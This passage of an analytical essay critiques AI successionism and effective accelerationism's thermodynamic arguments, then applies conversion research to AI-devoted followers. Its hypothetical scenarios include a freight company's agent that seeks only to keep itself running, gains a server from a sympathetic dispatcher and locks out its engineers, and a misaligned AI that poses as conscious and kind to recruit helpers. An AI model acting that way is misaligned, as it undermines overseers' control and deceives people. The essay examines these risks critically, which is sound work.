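Faggella addresses that question directly. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he has described a worthy successor as surpassing all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value." Written out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. An AI could exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive.
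2. Whatever exceeds humanity in these ways also has more moral value than humanity.
3. Whatever has the most moral value should determine the future.
4. Therefore, people should want such an AI to determine the future in their place.

The successionist claim that AI could surpass humans in capability is the easiest to grant. David Shapiro, a former successionist, still finds it compelling. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro argues that unless humans have souls, they are organic machines, and no law of science or engineering guarantees that they will stay ahead of other machines.

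The problem is the word "subsequently", which implies that moral value follows from capability. Bacteria are better at surviving than humans are, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic, but neither has more moral value. Capability alone does not seem to produce value, even in large amounts. Faggella partly answers this objection in his longer writings. He wants the successor to be conscious and to keep developing new powers, which he calls "potentia", a term from Spinoza. Shapiro tentatively interprets it as something like the spark of life. Adding consciousness makes the argument much more plausible, but it also makes consciousness the source of the value, and an AI could exceed humans at everything else without being conscious.

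Alexander tells two stories to show how much AI successors can vary. In the optimistic one, AIs with recognizable hopes and dreams live alongside humans for a while and then colonize the galaxy. They make art that humans could not understand, argue about politics and remember their makers fondly. In the pessimistic one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy, including all records that humans existed, into paperclips. Both successors are far more capable than humanity, so capability cannot explain why the first is preferable.

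Alexander would also want to know whether a successor is conscious, and whether it consists of distinct individuals or something closer to a hive. He thinks consciousness may be a basic feature of all information processing, or it may be rare. He would also want the successor to care about art, science and philosophy for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer would study physics to make better paperclip machinery, but it would have no use for music, which may exist only because of accidents in how human brains developed. Alexander expects the default outcome to fall between his two stories, and thinks an AI he would happily leave the future to will not appear by default. If he is right, an argument for accepting the best successor does not support accepting the one people are likely to get.

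Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, has a more basic objection. She thinks morality grows out of the way humans live, as social and vulnerable animals who depend on one another. In her view, it is therefore a mistake to imagine a pure, universal morality at which some utterly different being might outdo them. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, also objects to the word "superhuman" because she thinks it erases what is most important about being human. If she is right, an AI could not have "more moral value than all of humanity", because there is no common scale on which to compare the two.

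Successionists can point out that people already compare very different forms of life. Almost anyone would save a child from a fire before a mouse, and would explain the choice by what the child can feel and understand. If it makes sense to compare humans with simpler beings, it might also make sense to compare them with more advanced ones. This is a problem for the strictest form of Vallor's position. It helps Faggella less, because people make these comparisons using human concerns, and he needs one that would persuade humans to set those concerns aside. A successionist might instead accept Vallor's view and conclude that AIs will have a morality of their own that humans can't judge, but then humans couldn't judge it to be better either.

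Vallor attributes the idea's current appeal to social breakdown. The interview *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026) describes people as lonelier, more tired and less able to trust one another, and treats anti-humanism as a symptom. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* focuses on AI laboratories, where people who fear what they are building have a motive to believe that it will be for the best. Either account may be correct, but neither would show that the belief is false, because people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons.

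Now grant that an AI really is worth more than humanity. It still does not follow that it may replace humanity. For that, Faggella's argument needs a premise along these lines:

5. A more valuable being may displace a less valuable one, even against its will.

Alexander tests this by imagining an alien fleet on its way to Earth. Scientists learn that the aliens, who are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander argues that basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh comparisons of worth, and that beings who mean to kill everybody are not as superior as they think. People already apply this principle to each other. A brilliant surgeon may not take the house of the retired man next door, even if the surgeon does more good.

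Some successionists would answer that rights are useful rules for creatures of roughly equal power, and should give way when the stakes are as large as a galaxy full of happy minds. Even on those terms, the argument is incomplete. Call the value of the AI's future *a* and the value of humanity's *h*. Faggella claims that *a* is greater than *h*. But if the two can coexist without interfering with each other, a future with both is worth *a* + *h*, which is more than *a* alone. Replacement is better only if keeping humans around would reduce the value of the AI's future by more than *h*. This seems unlikely, given the size of the galaxy and the modest needs of one planet. Sutton's remark to the Wall Street Journal about humans holding the universe back describes the kind of case in which replacement would be better, but he did not claim that humans are in fact holding it back.

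The arithmetic better supports those who want AI to take charge and humans to live on, since leaving humans in control of everything might indeed mean losing a great deal. James Hughes, a sociologist and veteran transhumanist, also rejects that position. His *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026) borrows a point from the bioethicist Nick Agar, who argued in 2010 against radically enhancing human beings. Agar held that human values depend on what humans are, and that even a benevolent power leaves people under its rule if they cannot comprehend it. Hughes has disagreed with Agar about enhanced humans for 15 years, but he now thinks the argument works against superintelligent machines. Someone can therefore look forward to a posthuman future and still oppose AI successors, even worthy ones.

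### The argument from speciesism

Page's complaint to Musk was about fairness. He never spelled it out, but from the reports it seems to be this:

1. It is wrong to give a being less moral weight merely because of its species, or because it consists of silicon instead of carbon.
2. People who want humans, and not digital minds, to inherit the future give digital minds less weight for that reason alone.
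3. Therefore, their preference is wrong.

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s to criticize how people treat animals, and many ethicists accept his general principle. Page's description of his opponents as speciesists looks doubtful, although Musk accepted the label. Someone may oppose succession for reasons that don't depend on species, such as that digital minds might not be conscious or might kill people.

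A bigger problem is that the argument, even if sound, supports equality, not succession. If species makes no difference, a human counts for as much as a digital mind with the same capacities, and killing eight billion humans is as bad as deleting eight billion such minds. Page would need to add that digital minds have a stronger claim to the future than humans do, which takes him back to the argument from greater value and its difficulties. He would also need to explain how anyone could owe fairness to beings that do not exist yet. Hughes maintains that people have no obligation to create beings that will replace or govern them. Once digital minds exist, the principle would be a good argument against abusing them, and perhaps for giving them rights.

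Williams went further and defended the prejudice. He observed that racists usually feel the need to offer a reason, such as that the people they despise are less intelligent, and that these reasons are false. But people give "it's a human being" as a reason for helping someone without claiming that humans are superior to anything, and others understand it at once. Williams therefore thought that siding with humans was closer to family loyalty than to racism.

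Williams then imagined wise, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who concluded after careful study that the world would be better off without humans. Some people might accept the aliens' reasoning and feel that they ought to cooperate. Williams thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?"

Singer replied that people ask this question in every war and every racial or religious conflict to make doubt look like treason. A white supremacist could ask the same question of a white opponent of segregation. If loyalty to one's race is not a good enough answer, Singer saw no reason why loyalty to one's species should be.

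Singer is right that loyalty cannot settle what a group may do to others. But people can have different aims when they act out of loyalty. Segregationists wanted to keep privileges at other people's expense, whereas the humans in Williams's story want to avoid being wiped out, which needs much less justification. Alexander similarly argues that nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. So even a reader who agrees with Singer about animals can resist being replaced by force. But that reader cannot insist that humans must come first in every dispute with a digital mind just because they are human.

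### Would successionists accept any winner?

Someone who finds all these arguments convincing might still refuse to help a particular AI system, because successionists set different conditions for an acceptable successor. The risk that an AI system will gain committed helpers depends more on those conditions than on the belief in succession.

| Condition on the successor | Who has expressed it | Would they have reason to oppose a misaligned AI? |
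|---|---|---|
| It must be conscious and keep developing | Faggella | Yes, if it is unconscious or has narrow goals |
| People must accept it voluntarily | Sutton, talking to Patel | Yes, if it takes power by force |
| It must treat people humanely | Moravec implies this when he imagines a comfortable retirement | Yes, if it harms people |
| It must be free of human control | Page, as Tegmark reports him | Not much, since he expects free digital minds to turn out well |
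| It only has to win | Nobody above, though the thermodynamic argument of some accelerationists comes closest | No |

The freight company's agent from the earlier example would fail most of these tests. Its only known goal is to keep itself running, and nobody has any evidence that it is conscious. Marta, the dispatcher who rented it a server, believed that AI minds deserve to outlast human ones, but she did not consider which AI minds this applied to. If she had held Faggella's view and applied it carefully, she would have reported the agent to the engineers. Faggella himself has called for international coordination on advanced AI because, he says, a race could produce an unworthy successor.

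Sutton's position is less clear. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, and in the same season told the Wall Street Journal that human extinction might be OK. He may have meant that humans might one day choose to be replaced, or die out without anyone killing them. He also may not have made up his mind. De Garis's Cosmists do not want humans to die but would accept a serious risk of it. Someone with that view might help a dangerous system while sincerely hoping it would turn out to be kind.

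A successionist's conditions for supporting an AI protect other people only if the successionist can check whether the AI meets them. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and a chatbot can describe a rich inner life whether or not it has one. A misaligned AI that needed help from a follower of Faggella would have a strong incentive to present itself as conscious, curious and kind. Conditions about conduct are easier to check, since people can see whether a system has used force, but the follower may already have given the AI the help it needed before it does so.

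Alexander thinks that making a successor humans could be proud of takes the same work as making one they could trust to decide humanity's fate. A careful successionist should therefore support much of AI safety researchers' work, including finding out what goals AI systems have before giving them power. The two groups would disagree about a system that passed every test and was conscious, wise and gentle, if most people still wanted to remain in charge. Sutton's condition would oblige him to respect their refusal, but Faggella's definition of a worthy successor doesn't mention consent.

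## What does effective accelerationism infer from physics, and does it want humans replaced?

Sutton and Faggella try to persuade people that an AI could be a good successor. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) add a claim about physics. They think the universe favors whatever intelligence captures and uses the most energy, and that people should help that intelligence grow as fast as possible. The physics they cite is real, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The movement is divided on whether AI should replace humans. Its best-known founder calls himself a posthumanist and has no particular loyalty to biological life, while most people who call themselves e/acc seem to want growth and light regulation for the sake of humans.

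### From a Twitter joke to a tech ideology

An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several users replied asking what e/acc was, and that Jezos later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly post meant to provoke. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has supported much of the research on AI risk. An early e/acc manifesto, quoted by Studio Dirt, describes the universe as an optimization process and says technological growth "cannot be stopped."

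In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he was running Extropic, a startup that designs hardware for AI, so he has both a commercial and a philosophical interest in AI's growth. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he started the movement because he saw pessimism about technology spreading online in late 2021 and early 2022. He thought believing in a bad future makes it more likely, and he wanted to spread optimism the same way. He wrote the manifesto with another anonymous user, bayeslord.

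Prominent technologists soon showed their support, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Some added "e/acc" to their social media names or profiles, which takes almost no effort and doesn't show that they had read the movement's arguments from physics, let alone accepted them.

### The argument in the *Notes*

The fullest statement of the reasoning is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that Beff Jezos and bayeslord published on July 10, 2022. It uses two terms from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Free energy is energy that can still do something useful, like the energy in sunlight or gasoline. Entropy rises when that energy turns into waste heat. The argument runs roughly as follows:

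1. Matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Futures in which matter does this well are exponentially more probable.
2. Life began in this way. Evolution is a special case, because organisms that copy themselves use up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence is a quicker version of the same process, since it lets organisms notice patterns that lead to resources. Beyond some threshold, intelligence becomes conscious.
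4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to those that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Free competition adapts better than central control, because planners rely on models that are too simple for the system they want to manage.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of civilization and intelligence.
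7. Intelligence doesn't have to be biological, and it will need to move to other materials in order to spread to the stars.

The first five steps describe how the world works, and the sixth is about what people should do in response. Verdon and bayeslord credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher whose writing inspired earlier forms of accelerationism.

### What the Crooks relation compares

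For the first step, Verdon and bayeslord cite a theorem that they name after the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Crooks published his part in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. It applies when something pushes a system from one state to another while the surroundings stay at a constant temperature:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp((W − ΔF) / kT)

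- W is the work that the push does on the system in a single run.
- P_F(W) is the probability that the forward process takes that much work.
- P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse process, with the same pushes in the opposite order, gives that much work back.
- ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two states. As *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) explains, it equals the work that a perfectly reversible process would need.
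- T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Together, kT is about the energy of one molecule's random jostling.

The difference W − ΔF is the dissipated work, which ends up as waste heat. If a process dissipates no work, the right-hand side equals 1 and the process is as likely to run backward as forward. Physicists value the relation because, as *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) points out, it measures how irreversible behavior arises from laws of motion that work equally well forward and backward in time.

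Experiments support the Crooks relation. In *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, researchers used optical tweezers, which hold tiny objects with laser light, to pull folded RNA molecules open and let them refold, recording the work each time. The relation predicts that the distributions of work for unfolding and refolding cross where W equals ΔF. The researchers used this crossing point to calculate the folding energy, even from pulls that wasted up to about 50 kT.

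Suppose such a molecule has a ΔF of 50 kT, and one pull takes 60 kT of work. The pull dissipates 10 kT, and *e* to the power of 10 is about 22,000, so a pull that takes 60 kT is about 22,000 times more likely than a refolding that returns all 60 kT. If one pull in ten takes about that much work, only about one refolding in 220,000 will return it.

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that configurations of matter that acquire more free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely." The Crooks relation contains an exponential, but it compares the probability of a process with that of its reversal. For example, a dropped glass is far more likely to shatter than the pieces are to jump back together. That comparison doesn't determine how likely the glass is to be dropped, or to bounce instead of shattering.

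### Why more dissipation does not mean more likely

One future can dissipate more energy than another and still be less likely. In a hypothetical example, a system could reach either of two states within an hour. The simplifying assumption is that the energy it dissipates on the way accounts for all the entropy produced.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy dissipated on the way | 10 kT | 2 kT |
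| How much likelier the change is than its reversal | about 22,000 times | about 7 times |
| Chance of the reversal within an hour | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of reaching the state within an hour | about 1 in 45,000 | about 37% |

State A dissipates five times as much energy as B, but the system is about 17,000 times more likely to reach B. A might lie behind a high barrier, which would make it hard to enter or leave. The Crooks relation holds for both states, but it doesn't determine which is more likely without the values in the third row.

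England and his colleagues knew this. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper behind much of e/acc's physics, derived an equation that does compare two futures. In it, the logarithm of their relative odds depends on four things:

- how many microscopic arrangements each outcome includes;
- how likely each outcome is to revert to the starting point;
- how much heat the system dissipates, on average, on the way to each;
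- how much that heat varies from one path to another.

More average dissipation favors a future only if the other three terms stay the same. In the example, dissipation contributes 8 in favor of A, but the chance of reversal contributes almost 18 against it.

Perunov and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their equation "could be at all useful." Using it requires knowing the chances of reversal, and anyone who knew enough about the system to work those out might as well simulate it. The heat term is also hard to calculate because extremely rare paths can dominate the average. They dealt with part of the second problem by counting only likely paths. They then argued that among the vast number of arrangements that are about equally easy to reach, the ones that form will tend to be those that reliably absorb and dissipate energy. This idea about how order arises may well be right for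 some systems, but it is much more limited than the claim that the universe exponentially favors whatever uses the most energy.

### England's bound on self-replication

England had already used similar reasoning to work out the least heat that a living thing must produce when it copies itself. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, presented the idea, and the version he published a year later includes this formula:

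Δs_tot ≥ ln(g / δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Δs_tot is the total entropy, in units of k, that one act of copying produces in the replicator and its surroundings. Each replicator makes copies at rate g, and a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from at rate δ.

The formula comes from comparing a single bacterium and its food with two bacteria and less food. Over a short time τ, the chance of going from the first situation to the second is about gτ, and the chance of going back is about δτ. The entropy produced must be at least the logarithm of the ratio of the forward chance to the backward chance, which is ln(g/δ) because τ cancels.

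England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and has a half-life of about four years. He calculated that each copy must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the actual reaction releases about 10, which meets the minimum. The minimum is higher for molecules that copy faster or last longer. DNA can last for about 30 million years, which raises it to 16 kilocalories per mole, so the same reaction could not copy DNA at that speed.

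England's relation sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must dissipate, but this doesn't show that the replicator that dissipates the most will do best. A car needs some gasoline to travel 100 miles, but a leaking tank won't get it there sooner. The mathematical physicist Ruelle derived the relation by a different method and took the ideas seriously. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (Ruelle, 2015) describes a replicator that dissipates more heat as having "the potential to grow faster." Whether it does depends on its biology.

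Even the bound's link to growth is disputed. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general approach but argues that no replicator can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. If it often turned back in that way, thermodynamics would require the ingredients to form new replicators just as readily without a parent, which would not be replication. Real organisms instead die and break down into something else through a separate process.

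Kolchinsky tests the formula on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, using its observed death rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. The formula gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6, whereas England estimates that the bacterium actually produces about 330 billion. Both numbers can be correct, but the estimate is more than 40 billion times the minimum, so the formula explains almost nothing about how the bacterium grows. England had earlier calculated that *E. coli* produces less than three times the minimum heat, but in place of the death rate he used the chance that its proteins would spontaneously fall apart, which is not how bacteria normally die.

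### From bacteria to the universe

Verdon and bayeslord treat it as settled that life began through dissipative adaptation. Perunov and colleagues were more careful, writing that whether physics can give a general account of why some structures persist "remains tantalizingly open." In a 2015 article, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England warned that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet." He added that dissipation does not always increase over time, and in systems close to equilibrium it can even settle at a minimum.

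Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast anything happens. At ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, but the diamonds in rings don't noticeably turn into graphite. Speed depends on the barriers between one state and another. A physical tendency toward a technological civilization, if there were one, might therefore take longer to have any effect than the universe will last, so it wouldn't support a timetable for AI.

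The anonymous physics essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* tests the argument by comparing Earth with Mercury. Sunlight that reaches Earth mostly ends up as heat that radiates into space, whether it passes through a forest or warms bare rock. Mercury has no life, but it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as Earth does because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. A reader objected that a tree may still dissipate energy more efficiently than bare soil. The author agreed that this might depend on details such as the color of the soil, in which case no general law favors the tree.

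The argument is even weaker at the scale of the universe. England's equations describe a system that receives energy from outside, as Earth does from the Sun, but as far as anyone knows, the universe has no outside source of energy. Black holes also contain far more entropy than stars, planets and living things put together, so the surest way to produce more entropy would be to throw everything into one. By the essay's estimate, a civilization that stopped two black holes from merging near an inhabited system would prevent more entropy than it could produce in many billions of years, even if it used all the energy of the Milky Way. Saving the people in that system would therefore go against the kind of will that Verdon and bayeslord attribute to the universe.

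### Fisher's theorem and the free market

The fifth step, on free competition, relies on a theorem from biology. Verdon and bayeslord write that any population's average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that a society adapts faster when it allows more variety in companies, products and ideas.

The theorem, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, is narrower than this. It concerns the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes individuals can pass on. It also covers only the change that natural selection causes directly, so average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse.

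Imagine birds that raise an average of two surviving chicks each, and measure a bird's fitness by the number it raises. Some raise none and others raise four, but nearly all the difference comes from luck with the weather. Suppose the total variance in fitness is 1, and the additive genetic part is 0.04. Natural selection then adds 0.04 divided by 2, or 0.02 chicks, to the average in one generation. Doubling the variance due to luck would make the number of chicks vary more without speeding up this increase.

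Companies have no genes, and luck also explains much of the variation in their success. A defender of e/acc could answer that companies copy each other's methods, and that other equations describe selection among anything that passes on its traits. This is a reasonable way to study markets, but those equations don't show that deregulation produces more useful variety. Antitrust laws, for example, restrict companies but can leave a market with more of them. A company can also become "fitter" by dumping its waste in a river, at the expense of everyone downstream.

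Verdon and bayeslord have a better argument for markets that doesn't depend on a theorem. Planners see only part of what is going on, information gets distorted as it moves up a hierarchy, and one corrupt official at the top can do enormous damage. These are good reasons to distrust central planning, and economists have made similar points for a century. But if society is too complex to predict for these reasons, nobody can be confident about the results of rapid AI development, including that they will be good.

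### From "likely" to "good"

Even if all the physics were correct, the sixth step, that people should help the process along, would not follow. As the 18th-century philosopher David Hume pointed out, facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. Sutton's argument from inevitability has the same gap. It is also odd to urge people to obey a law of nature, since they cannot disobey one. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* observes that someone who falls out of an airplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can slow AI down, any physical tendency toward it is not very strong.

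Verdon answered this objection in a Twitter thread. He joked that physics does show what "ought" to happen, in the sense of what will probably happen, and admitted that he was confusing the two meanings on purpose. He then argued more seriously that people get their values from their culture, that cultures compete, and that the values that survive are the ones that help their holders grow. He concluded that what people value and what thermodynamics favors will converge in the long run.

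This may be a fair prediction about which values will become common, but it doesn't show that those values will be good. Conquest has often spread values, and someone whose country is about to lose a war can expect the victor's beliefs to prevail and still have good reason to reject them.

The movement also has more ordinary, stronger reasons for wanting growth. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people cooperate far more when resources are growing than when they are shrinking. Growth also pays for medicine, housing and cheap energy. But these reasons depend on growth being good for people, so they can't justify growth that leaves no people to enjoy it.

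### Does e/acc want humans replaced?

The *Notes* are ambiguous about human replacement. Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." By contrast, they consider transhumanism too attached to the human form, and they expect future generations to find that attachment as quaint as the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. They add that "parts of e/acc", including Beff, consider themselves posthumanists.

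The *Notes* don't say that humans should die or that AI should take power by force. The statement that consciousness "will have to be transduced" to other materials could refer to people moving their own minds into machines. The *Notes* also compare new kinds of intelligence to forks in evolution, after which an old species can live on alongside the new one. But they don't make human survival a condition of success.

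Critics read Verdon more harshly. Mowshowitz, in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), concludes that Verdon supports actions that he thinks would probably kill everyone, and believes this would be good. Some of Mowshowitz's readers objected that he had neglected what Verdon wrote. One passed on a friend's interpretation, in which Verdon trusts markets to keep AI from exterminating people because their deaths would destroy so much value. On this interpretation, Verdon would be glad for AI to outlive humans if an asteroid killed them all. Many people who care about humanity might agree with that. The *Notes* don't answer the harder question of what he would choose if a conscious AI and humanity could not both survive.

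One claim in the *Notes* makes the question more worrying. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but unconscious, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic advantage over them. They offer no evidence for this. Nobody has shown that consciousness makes a system more efficient, and chess programs beat every human player without any sign of it. Faggella also wants a successor to be conscious, but he treats consciousness as a requirement that an AI could fail to meet. Someone who accepts the claim in the *Notes* could treat an AI's victory as proof that it was conscious, so any AI that won would meet the requirement.

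### Followers who only want to build

Most of the movement seems to want something more modest. Mowshowitz, though a critic of Verdon, cites surveys in which only perhaps 15% of people willing to use the label accepted the position he attributes to Verdon. He thinks most of the others want people to survive but have not thought this through.

Supporters' own statements tend to suggest that they don't want humans replaced. One anonymous supporter, quoted in The New Atlantis, urges people to build "a family, a startup, a spaceship, a robot, or better energy policy." Someone who wanted humanity to end would be unlikely to encourage people to start families. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* praises the movement for its libertarian politics and enthusiasm for space. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Lonsdale welcomes it as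 a counterforce to pessimism and to campaigns for less economic growth, and his interview with Verdon explores how it could be compatible with religion.

Bayeslord has also denied that the movement opposes work on alignment, which he called valuable "reliability engineering." According to The New Atlantis, he and Verdon have repeatedly said that they support aligning AI with human welfare, as long as fear doesn't guide technology. This fits the milder interpretation of the *Notes*, since there would be little point in aligning AI with the welfare of people it was about to replace. Their statements may also partly reflect a wish to calm critics. The musician Grimes had warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and encouraging calls for regulation.

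Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, adopts the movement's economics without its posthumanism. It lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints" and borrows Land's idea of a self-reinforcing machine made of technology and markets. It is as hostile to caution as the *Notes*, and it says that slowing AI down is a form of murder when people die whom AI could have saved. But Andreessen says the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and insists that it works for people. He thinks the human population could easily grow to 50 billion and then settle other planets. His manifesto might lead someone to fight an AI safety law, but it would be a poor reason to help an AI system seize power from humans.

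### Verdon since 2023

In later statements, Verdon has focused more on what AI could do for people. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 that "augmenting ourselves with machines" was the path forward. He still made the thermodynamic argument, claiming that the laws of physics make a better future statistically likely. When Fridman asked about armies of chatbots, Verdon replied that freedom of speech should not belong only to biological beings. He expects AI systems to have good ideas about how to steer civilization and thinks people should listen to them. Listening to AI systems would not mean obeying them, but it would give them more influence over public decisions.

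Verdon is still the movement's main public representative in 2026. In July he gave a long interview to the physicist Stephen Hsu, released as the Manifold episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, subtitled "Machine God of Loving Grace." About 23 minutes of it cover e/acc's physics, and the last part covers the debate over pausing AI. Hsu recorded the interview for *Machine God*, a documentary he made with John Greer and Lei Huang. In a September Manifold episode, also called *Machine God*, the filmmakers discussed the film, including reasons to slow down and the danger that humans will gradually lose influence to AI. Verdon is not known to have since withdrawn the line about having no allegiance to biology.

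Verdon's principles give him at least one reason to resist an AI takeover. He and bayeslord object to central control because it suppresses variety and depends on a few points of failure, and a single AI system that ruled the world would have both faults. Fridman similarly suggested that swarms of bots could reduce the diversity of thought that Verdon wants to protect. A follower who took this objection seriously would refuse to help the freight company's agent lock out the company's engineers, at least if the agent was also trying to shut down the company's competitors. But a follower who cared only about the "will of the universe" might wait to see whether the agent or the engineers won, and then conclude that the winner deserved to win.

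## How do such movements win and keep members?

Verdon and Faggella try to win people over with arguments. Sociologists who have studied how people join new religious movements think friends matter more than arguments. Most people who encounter such a movement never join, and many who join soon leave. Those who give up a great deal for the cause usually spend much of their time with other believers. An AI system could provide some of that company, but nobody has shown that this produces committed followers.

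### Friends before doctrine

In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. They disguised its name. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, identify its members as early American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

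1. They felt a lasting and acute tension, such as an unhappy marriage or a thwarted ambition.
2. They looked to religion to solve their problems.
3. They thought of themselves as seekers after religious truth.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move, a failed business or the end of college.
5. They formed an emotional bond with at least one member.
6. They had no outside ties strong enough to pull them back.
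7. They spent time with members every day, or even every hour.

The first six conditions were enough to make someone a "verbal convert", who sincerely professed the belief but did little about it. Only people who also met the seventh became "total converts", who lived together, gave their wages to a common fund and spent their free time recruiting.

People usually formed bonds with members before they came to believe. The group's missionary, whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee, first befriended one housewife, and the next four converts were that woman's friends, a friend's husband and his workmate. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." All five professed belief for months without giving up much. They became total converts only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them, close to the homes of the others. Ties outside the group could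 be just as powerful. One student was about to join, but he tearfully left because his new wife was uncomfortable with the group. He still thought the message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it.

Lofland and Stark studied one group and had full information on only 15 converts. They did not systematically compare these converts with similar people who stayed away, so they could not show that all seven conditions were necessary. Lofland later said that he had not meant the model for wider use, according to Breschel in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Stark, however, kept its central idea. He considered agreement with a creed secondary to social connections, according to *Died* (2022), an obituary in Christianity Today.

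Applying the model to AI devotion is an inference, but if it holds, a chatbot could meet some of the model's conditions unusually well. Miss Lee had to move house to be available to five people all day, whereas a chatbot can answer every follower at once, at any hour. Family and friends may also have less chance to intervene, because they can't see a private conversation. But many AI devotees have no congregation, and Way of the Future never held a service. When one of Miss Lee's converts began to doubt, others were there to talk them out of it. A follower might bond emotionally with the chatbot instead, but it is unknown whether that bond could replace human ones.

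### A thousand workshop guests

By the mid-1970s many parents blamed brainwashing for their grown children's decision to join such groups. Opponents of the Unification Church told them that its techniques were almost irresistible and the effects almost irreversible. Some parents paid tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped converts and locked them up until they gave up the faith.

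Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the claim by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. She also lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time and interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for eight hours or more. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that 90% of the workshop guests did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 4% of the guests were still full-time members after two years.

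The recruitment technique failed on nine people in ten and wore off for most of the rest, so it was neither irresistible nor irreversible. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential converts at around the same time got very similar results. Barker expected both the person and the surroundings to play a part, so she did not conclude that converts chose in complete freedom. Her critics have pointed out that 4% is a remarkably high share of people for a short workshop to turn into full-time missionaries. Others think "brainwashing" better describes how groups keep members than how they recruit them. But most members in Barker's sample left without being rescued, and she later found that a large majority of the first generation born into the church had left too.

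Many people whose parents had them kidnapped for deprogramming went back to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Families who try to cut someone off from a chatbot by force might get a similar result, though nobody has studied this.

Low conversion rates would matter less to a recruiter that could talk to everyone. If ten million people discussed spiritual questions with a chatbot and one in 10,000 became a lasting follower, there would be 1,000 followers. By comparison, Barker told a radio audience that the Unification Church had fewer than 150 members in Britain. The one in 10,000 rate is invented, and Barker's 4% can't replace it because her guests had already agreed to spend days with the church.

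### How fast movements grow

Suppose a movement has 2,000 members, about the number Levandowski said were involved in Way of the Future in 2023. After ten years, it would have 2,800 members if it grew by 40% a decade, or about 57,900 (2,000 × 1.4¹⁰) if it grew by 40% a year.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, is an example of a very successful new religion. It has kept detailed membership records from the start, and *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) lists its membership from 1830 to 1995. The church grew by 40% between 1900 and 1910. Over the 160 years from 1835, it grew from 8,835 members to 9.4 million, an average of about 55% a decade, or 4.5% a year. The table shows how the imaginary movement would grow at the church's rates.

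| Growth rate | Members after ten years | Time to reach one million |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a decade (Latter-day Saints, 1900–1910) | 2,800 | About 185 years |
| 55% a decade (Latter-day Saints' average, 1835–1995) | About 3,100 | About 143 years |
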